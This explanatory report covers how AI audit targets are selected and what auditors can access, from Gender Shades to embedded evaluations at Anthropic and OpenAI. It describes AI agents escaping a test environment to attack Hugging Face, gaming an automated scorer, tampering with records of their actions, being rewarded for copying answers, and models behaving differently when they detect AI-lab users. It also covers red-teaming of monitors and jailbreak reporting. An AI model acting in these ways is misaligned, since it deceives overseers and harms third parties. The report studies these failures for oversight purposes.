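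Random selection also makes an audit harder to avoid. A company that learns how a risk score works can improve the indicators without improving the product, but it can't influence a random draw. Under American telecommunications rules, certification bodies must audit random samples of products already on sale to confirm that they still meet the requirements.

A lottery among the handful of frontier developers would make little sense, particularly where the law requires audits of all the large ones, but random selection is more useful for choosing which models to examine within an audit. Halden, the invented developer, could hide its three late tests by choosing which four of its twelve models the auditor examines. If the auditor draws four at random, the chance of including at least one late test is about 75%.

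### The Hugging Face break-in

A serious incident can make the choice of target obvious, but sometimes only after a delay. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13 and that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. It found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. A system for selecting targets by incident would have had no disclosed incident to act on before July 16, and it would not have identified OpenAI as the target for several days after that.

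OpenAI asked METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, to carry out the outside inquiry that followed. No regulator ordered it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed on July 29. The inquiry would answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about the test and set the dates the inquiry would cover, June 26 to July 13.

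Within those limits, three of the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive appeared to be learning how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

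The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. It took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models for this work. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the agents misled it.

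OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set chosen by a simpler search. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This kind of random check takes little work and would suit any audit in which the organization being audited assembles the evidence.

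The most important omissions came from the scope. METR did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents might do something worse, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also did not cover the unauthorized message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

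OpenAI's own investigation did look at training, and found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior. In one case, an agent exploited a flaw to copy the answer to its task and was rewarded, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it. Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did over a few days in July, but not OpenAI's explanation of why they did it.

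The inquiry answered factual questions without judging OpenAI against a standard, so it was not strictly an audit. But it shows how selection by incident works when the company decides whether to let outsiders in. METR says it knew its report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

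A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* suggested compulsory investigations for incidents above a set severity, with access like that of American transport-accident investigators. Investigators would then not depend on the company's continued consent, but someone other than the company would have to learn of the incident and judge its severity. Public authorities already have some powers of their own. Alabama's attorney general, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of a separate investigation.

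### Incident reports as a source of targets

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that make frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. In Illinois, where the law takes effect in January 2027, a developer has 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours. In the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

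- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

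It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified. The published accounts mention no deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of $1 billion, so it would have to qualify on the grounds of deception. Some agents tampered with records of their own actions, but mostly to fool an automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the inquiry, writes in a summary that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". OpenAI could not easily argue that ExploitGym, a hacking test, was designed to provoke deception, but it could argue that the break-in did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the definition leaves room for doubt about 700 agents attacking another company, it will probably miss many smaller warnings.

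The Illinois reports are also of limited use for choosing audit targets. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. It keeps individual reports out of public records and will publish an anonymized summary each year from 2029, so an outside auditor could not tell which developer had repeated incidents. The section on incidents doesn't provide for an extra audit after a report. This matters less for large developers, which will be audited every year anyway. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must report incidents but don't need an audit, so a report could be the state's main reason to look more closely at them.

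Deborah Raji, the lead author of the comparison of audit systems, has proposed a broader approach, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). A national incident system would collect reports of harm from algorithms and use them to decide which audits come first. Certified outside auditors would then get access to company data through a regulator. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission for a central role because it already had an incident database and enforcement powers. The proposal resembles the FDA's system for drugs already on sale, in which patients, caregivers and doctors report bad reactions, specialists assess the reports, and the agency can order further studies or change a drug's label.

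A national system would pick up harms that the state laws don't cover. If faulty software rejects a tenant, that is not a critical safety incident, but 400 similar reports about one product would be a strong reason to audit it. Raji and colleagues suggest that regulators could then invite auditors to bid for the work or offer rewards for finding the fault. They also want the system to seek out reports from minority groups and adjust for differences in how often people report.

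The experience in Ohio suggests that an incident-reporting system would need staff to sort the reports and a fixed share of auditors kept on routine and random work. It would also need a rule requiring companies and public bodies to disclose which algorithms they use. A MacArthur Foundation notice about a paper by Raji and two colleagues at the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, lists incident reporting and mandatory disclosure among the paper's recommendations. Without disclosure, a rejected tenant would probably blame the landlord and not report the software.

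## Audits that outsiders start without the company's consent

Academics, journalists and civil society groups can examine an AI product without waiting for a law, a regulator or an invitation, and they decide for themselves what to examine. They tend to look for products that reach many people or may be harming a particular group, and for claims about those products that they can test from outside. Access often determines the choice, because an uninvited auditor can study only what is available through a website, a download or an API (a connection that lets other software send queries).

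For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They chose Microsoft's and IBM's because both companies had large shares of the market. Earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each work better on their own populations, so they included Face++, from a Chinese company, to test whether the same was true of guessing gender. They left out Google because it offered no gender classifier to the public at the time.

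Access also skews which products outsiders test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside testing of generative AI was concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test on their own computers, and OpenAI's popular models, which they could reach through an API. A company like Tern, the invented laboratory that sells its biology model to a few research groups, would probably never attract an uninvited audit, so a lack of outside criticism of a model may only mean that outsiders had no access to it.

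### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the usual test photographs hid errors. In two existing collections, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. They built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three programs, with these error rates:

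| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

A customer who saw only the first row might have thought Microsoft's program worked for everyone, even though it misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women.

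The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained some of this. But the South African portraits were of comparable resolution and included many people from both halves of the scale, and all of Microsoft's errors on them involved darker-skinned women. Gender Shades did not establish the cause. Skin tone itself may have caused the errors, or the programs' training photographs may have lacked certain facial features and styles of dress. The researchers also did not apply a legal or technical pass mark, so the study was strictly an evaluation, though it is usually called an audit.

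### What happened to the companies it named

In December 2017 the researchers sent their paper, with the company names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and the maker of Face++. The names became public the following February. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three companies' programs again and added programs from Amazon and a small company called Kairos. Their study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), is the closest thing to a test of how being chosen as an audit target affects a company.

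| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two companies took about six months. The collection includes about 270 darker-skinned women. Amazon's program got roughly 85 of them wrong and Microsoft's new version about four, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

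It is harder to say whether the audit caused the improvement. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from an even worse start. The researchers also didn't choose these comparison companies at random. They chose Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. That audit hadn't named Kairos, but the company had already read the results, so it is a poor stand-in for one that no audit had influenced.

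Other evidence makes a causal effect likely. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Amazon updated its program after it became a target in the 2019 study. *Saving Face* (2020), which used a different set of photographs, found that the gap between Amazon's best-served and worst-served groups had fallen to half a percentage point. At Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had tested, the gap was 19.1 points. None of these studies can separate the effects of private notice, bad publicity and rivalry with the other companies on the list.

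The improvements were also narrow. *Saving Face* found large gaps between groups on tasks that the earlier audits had not tested, and suggests that public audits may push companies to fix only what auditors measure. An outsider's choice of test may therefore also determine what the company fixes. Some fixes also cause harm. IBM responded to the criticism by building a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

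### Legal risks for the auditor

Gender Shades limited its legal risk by sending photographs through the same commercial interface that paying developers use. Testing a chatbot's safeguards is riskier, because the auditor has to try to get around them, and most companies' terms of service forbid that. A company can close the auditor's account or sue for breach of contract.

In the United States, a company may sue outside auditors under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Serious violations are crimes. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act adds liability for breaking technical locks on copyrighted material.

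Courts have narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal trial court held that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the Act. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

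These rulings don't remove the risk of a contract claim. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that copying data from public web pages probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the trial court later ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

The Justice Department has gone further than the courts on criminal charges. In a 2022 policy, it told prosecutors not to charge people for "good-faith security research", meaning testing for security flaws. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives racist answers or dangerous medical advice may not qualify. Ilona Cohen, the legal chief of HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding software flaws, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The policy also doesn't stop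 companies from suing researchers.

Losing an account may be the more immediate worry. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In one public case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator produced what he called visual plagiarism. The company suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blocks on their credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

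Fear of such penalties also affects which targets researchers choose. In an informal survey by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, researchers described an incentive to study milder problems, such as text instead of more provocative images. The survey covered people who had gone ahead with safety research anyway, so it missed anyone whom the risks had deterred entirely.

### A research safe harbor

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose a research safe harbor consisting of two promises from AI companies. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue good-faith researchers under computer-misuse or copyright laws, and would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. Under the technical promise, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend the researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore any account it had closed by mistake.

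In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid other people's data and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that power for themselves in their policies at the time.

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to cover some model-safety research after reading a draft of the paper. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for its customers to adopt. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support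 researchers if someone else sues them.

The HackerOne promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose Corvane, the fictional maker of a hiring tool, builds a new version on Halden's general-purpose model. An auditor who tests the tool with Corvane's permission could still break Halden's terms. Halden could also tell Corvane to block the tests, so the auditor needs a promise from both companies.

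A company's promise can't prevent criminal prosecution either. This matters most for image and video generators, where a test can produce illegal material. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that governments issue guidance for that kind of testing and, where appropriate, write a safe harbor into law. Legislation could also protect researchers who test the systems of companies that refuse to make any promise, which may most need outside scrutiny.

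### Reporting a flaw that affects several companies

A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, may work on several companies' models, and the person who finds it then has to warn each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and public databases. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know which systems existed. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

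They propose a single form for reporting flaws. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and ends there, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise the reporter fills in as few as six fields and can send the result to developers, security centers and incident databases at once. The form covers safety problems as well as security flaws, which draws on a 2025 paper also led by Longpre.

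*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination center could sort such reports. Each report would carry tags, and recipients would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might subscribe to everything tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to everything tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

A shared form solves the problem of whom to tell about a flaw, but a developer can still ignore even a well-organized report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have tried early versions of the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up triage. They also say it is not a tool for meeting legal reporting duties.

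### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union gives some researchers a legal right to data, so they do not have to rely on a company's goodwill. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the designated platforms and search engines to share data for research on systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections or children. It has two main routes:

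- Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the service, such as posts. Researchers apply to the company.
- Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which might include user profiles or internal tests of new features. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the service is established, decides on the request. For most platforms that country is Ireland.

The second route could reveal much more, but it is slow. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described the requirements. Applicants must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the research and show how they will protect the data. They must apply separately for each platform. They must also describe data they have never seen, because the catalogs that platforms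 must publish are still superficial. By mid-September 2026, the coordinators had approved no requests under Article 40(4).

Public data has been easier to get, though companies disagree about what counts as public and some are slow to answer. ChatGPT's search function comes under the Act's strictest tier in January 2027, but public data will be of limited use for studying it. A chatbot's answers, unlike posts on a social network, normally appear only to the person who asked. Researchers who want to study the answers other users get would need non-public data or volunteers willing to share their conversations.

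Enforcement has so far concentrated on public data, which doesn't help researchers who are still waiting for non-public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) calls this the Commission's first non-compliance decision under the Act. One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. X is challenging the fine in court, and the US government has announced that it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission approved X's plan for complying in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

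### What companies object to

Privacy was the platforms' main argument against Article 40. According to Bruns's summary, they said their data was highly sensitive and researchers would handle it carelessly. Bruns points out that the platforms regularly sell such data. This casts doubt on their motives, but selling personal data doesn't make it safe to share more widely. A better answer to the privacy argument is that applicants must meet security standards and complete data-protection assessments, which are part of why the process is so slow.

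AI developers worry that attackers could pose as researchers to gain protection from lawsuits and account suspensions. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a person's conduct, so anyone who broke the law or the agreed rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court examines the conduct afterwards. It is less convincing for account suspensions, which a company may need to impose while someone is extracting instructions for a weapon. Their other suggestion, that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, seems more suitable for suspensions.

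Publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it can also help attackers. A confidentiality period reduces this danger, but it needs a fixed end. Otherwise, a company could keep a serious flaw secret by never fixing it. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's policy is to ask researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with the company while supporting their right to publish.

Companies also complain that outsiders misread their results. After Gender Shades, IBM reported that its new program misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, whereas the auditors had counted every answer. Both figures can be correct, because IBM's applies to customers who discard uncertain answers and the auditors' applies to customers who use them all. To judge IBM's figure, a customer would also need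 to know how many photographs the 99% cutoff excludes, and whether it excludes darker-skinned women more often than other people.

A company's complaint that an outside auditor tested the wrong system has more force with chatbots. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the request, and the company may change either one during the study. An auditor can reduce the risk of error by recording dates and versions and by showing the company the results before publication, as Gender Shades did. If the company won't say which version the auditor tested, its later complaint that the version was wrong deserves less weight.

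### When an uninvited audit finds a fault

An uninvited auditor's finding usually has no legal effect of its own, so the company doesn't have to answer it, publish it or fix the fault. Microsoft, IBM and the maker of Face++ updated their programs without being legally ordered to. In June 2020, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon also announced limits on selling face recognition to police, but the announcements followed nationwide protests over racial injustice, so the audits were at most one of several causes.

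An outside audit has legal consequences only if someone with legal standing takes up its findings. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited Gender Shades in letters to the FBI and two other federal agencies, but such letters do not oblige an agency to act. The European Commission, however, can demand information from the services it has designated, investigate them and fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Researchers' findings can give it a reason to start. Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether private individuals can sue a platform for breaking the Act, so for now a researcher who finds a breach depends mainly on the regulator taking an interest.

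A finding can also fall outside the law that seems to cover it. New York City's hiring-tool law requires a yearly bias audit but not a good result, so an outsider who proved that Corvane's hiring tool rejected too many women would not have shown a breach of that law. A rejected applicant would have to bring a claim under discrimination law, or a civil rights agency would have to investigate.

Outsiders are more likely to prompt an official investigation if they design the test around a specific legal rule. If equally qualified Black and white renters get different answers from a tenant-screening tool, a housing agency has grounds to investigate and can demand internal records that the auditor never saw. By contrast, a program that often misjudges the gender of darker-skinned women may break no law until somebody uses it to make a decision about them.

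## What the auditor may examine

Once a company has been chosen for an audit, somebody has to choose which of its models, safeguards, decisions and records to examine, because a frontier developer has far too many for one audit. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits as a whole, though not necessarily each one, to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

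*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with three areas: how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, how it restricts what those agents can do, and whether its models pursue the goals it intended (alignment). All three are central to the risks of internal use, and outsiders can hardly judge them without seeing the company's own systems.

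### From a vague question to a testable one

An auditor can't answer the question "is this model safe?" until somebody specifies a standard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify particular safety claims by the developer. Apollo's current project at OpenAI applies this to the worry that a model might secretly work against its developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, which are roughly these:

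- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Each claim could be false, and each needs different evidence, such as training records for the first and logs of internal use for the third. The claims also depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, logs of internal use that showed no subversion would be weaker evidence that it had never attempted any.

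Halden, the invented developer, has promised to test every model for its ability to assist cyberattacks. Suppose its framework also rules out releasing a model that scores above 40 on this test. For any one release, the auditor can then ask:

- Did Halden run the test before the release? The auditor compares the automatic dates in the two logs.
- Did it test the version it released? The auditor compares digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights.
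- Was the score 40 or lower? The auditor recalculates it from the raw results.
- Could the test have revealed the ability? The auditor repeats it with better tools and more attempts.
- Did the people who approved the release know the result? The auditor reads the approval record and asks them.

Suppose Halden's model scored 31 in Halden's own test, which allowed one attempt at each task, but scores 46 when the auditor allows ten. Halden ran the promised test on time, but the result did not support the release. An auditor who checked only the test date would have reported full compliance. Whether Halden also broke its promise depends on whether the framework specified the number of attempts.

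Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". AI companies rarely make structured claims that outsiders can verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to relying on the fourth question, about whether the test could have revealed the ability. It has much less force against checks of dates and versions, which auditors can already do. Auditors can therefore check whether a company kept its promise without waiting for a way to judge whether the promise was good enough.

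### Which failures matter

Financial auditors focus on material errors, which are errors that could change a decision by someone relying on the accounts. A common starting point for the threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit. Materiality affects both what auditors check and what they report.

Suppose Halden's engineers produce 600 model versions a year and discard most of them within hours. The auditor checks only versions that can act on the open internet or that more than 50 employees use. That leaves 40, few enough to check them all. The auditor's report should explain this choice, so that readers know the other 560 went unchecked. The auditor should also set the criteria itself, because Halden could set ones that excluded its worst failures.

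A percentage is a poor measure of materiality in AI, because one version could do most of the harm. One untested version out of 600 is less than 0.2%, but it could be the only one able to break into a power grid. Auditors therefore have to judge failures by their possible consequences. Halden's three late tests were probably material, even though the models turned out to be harmless, because employees were using the models before anyone at Halden knew that.

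The Illinois law requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe any "material deviations", but it does not define "material". Two careful auditors could therefore treat Halden's late tests differently.

### What each kind of access can establish

Anyone can question a released model through its public interface. This can prove that a fault exists, but not that the model has no faults, and it leaves out models that the company uses only internally. Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed the user's identity. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at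 an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Newer models don't, so this adaptation is harder to detect.

Access to the model itself can include its weights, its unedited reasoning, versions without safeguards, and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A version without safeguards lets an auditor measure what the model can do separately from how well the safeguards hold. Checkpoints can show when a behavior first appeared. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, but until recently most outside tests used the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. Even with full access to a model, an auditor can't learn from it whether anyone at the company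 acted on a bad test result.

Documents such as test reports and minutes can show what people knew and when. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it received unredacted internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. But documents contain only what someone chose to write down, and the company usually chooses which ones to hand over. Auditors can also receive too many. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents "can't get anything done" and mainly need access to people.

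In an interview, an engineer can point to the few documents that matter or admit that everyone ignores a written rule. But employees can misremember and may fear for their jobs. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations, which would at least keep managers out of the room. An auditor should still look for a record or a test result that confirms what an employee says.

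With access to live internal systems, an auditor can test whether a safeguard works in practice. In March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities. Anthropic had not known about them, so its documents could not have listed them. The exercise was short and covered only some of the monitoring, so it could not show that the rest worked. An auditor with live access still needs documents, because they may discover that a monitor misses some agents but need the company's framework to know whether the company had promised to cover them.

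### Four levels of assurance

Two audit reports that find no breach can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how much each auditor relied on the company's word. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Confidence in the result | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Sound if that information is accurate and complete | The best practice at the time; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
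| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Higher, because the auditor can check more of what the company says | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer untested assumptions | High, but the company could still hide something serious | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough evidence to expose deliberate concealment | The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

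Suppose Halden secretly trained a thirteenth model and left it out of its records. An AAL-1 auditor could describe the other twelve accurately and never learn of it. At AAL-2, the auditor might notice that Halden had used more computing power than twelve models need. To rule out a thirteenth model, the auditor would have to account for all of Halden's computing hardware, including any undisclosed hardware.

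### The Illinois access clause

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to access "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, according to the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly. This includes unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, such as its frontier AI framework and the report that accompanies each new model.

What is necessary depends on what the auditor has to judge. The audit covers the section of the Act on frontier AI frameworks, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If Halden promises in its framework to run a test before any employee uses a model, the auditor can demand the test logs. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to enforce them. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different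 section, so the auditor does not have to check whether Halden reported an incident within 72 hours unless Halden promises in its framework to meet that deadline.

The word "materials" clearly covers documents and data, but it is less clear whether it covers interviews, tests of an unreleased model or the use of live monitoring systems. An auditor could argue that it must talk to people to judge a safety chief's real power, and a developer could reply that a conversation is not a material. The clause does not name anyone to settle such a dispute. The auditor's report must describe the information it reviewed, so it can at least show what the developer refused to provide.

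The developer may impose security measures to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can require confidentiality and review at its premises, and restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of materials. These measures can limit how the auditor handles evidence but not which evidence it sees. For example, Halden could require the auditor to read test logs in a locked room, but it could not redact the dates.

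Very strict measures could still ruin an audit. An auditor needs notes to reliably compare hundreds of test dates with hundreds of release dates, and copies to show a second auditor how it reached a finding. The Act requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but its audit provisions do not mention keeping the logs behind the report. If the developer also had to preserve everything the auditor examined, someone else could check the finding later without removing any documents from the building.

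### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

For now, the deepest access comes from voluntary agreements. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access comparable to what the company's own risk teams have. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

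Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that, under its October arrangement with METR, Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' published conclusions but can redact information. Amodei had said that Anthropic could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavorable.

The first report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important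 evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier study of four developers including Anthropic, needed much less redaction. The only redactions that mattered to its conclusions were noted in the text. This is partly because the speed of a company's research is more commercially sensitive than whether its agents misbehave. But the November report shows that evaluators can see more while the public learns little about their evidence.

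OpenAI announced narrower assignments for four organizations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will assess the four claims about subversion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors.
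- Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work.

The most detailed public terms for OpenAI's program come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from Apollo's statements.

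| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Agreed models, records and tasks for each assessor |
| Veto | None over METR's conclusions | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Any non-public information; METR can say whether its findings depended on it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
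| Delay | METR published its first report three weeks after Anthropic announced the access | OpenAI's principles include time to fix findings before publication |

The difference in scope matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. If Transluce suspects that a model learned to pass one of OpenAI's alignment tests during training and wants to see more of the training data, it has to ask OpenAI, which decides whether to provide it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR has more freedom at OpenAI because it can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

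The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and a company's internal use of its models is one of the main reasons to give evaluators access inside the company. If Transluce found a serious fault in that model, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it, because the committee receives the full findings, but Transluce could not tell the public.

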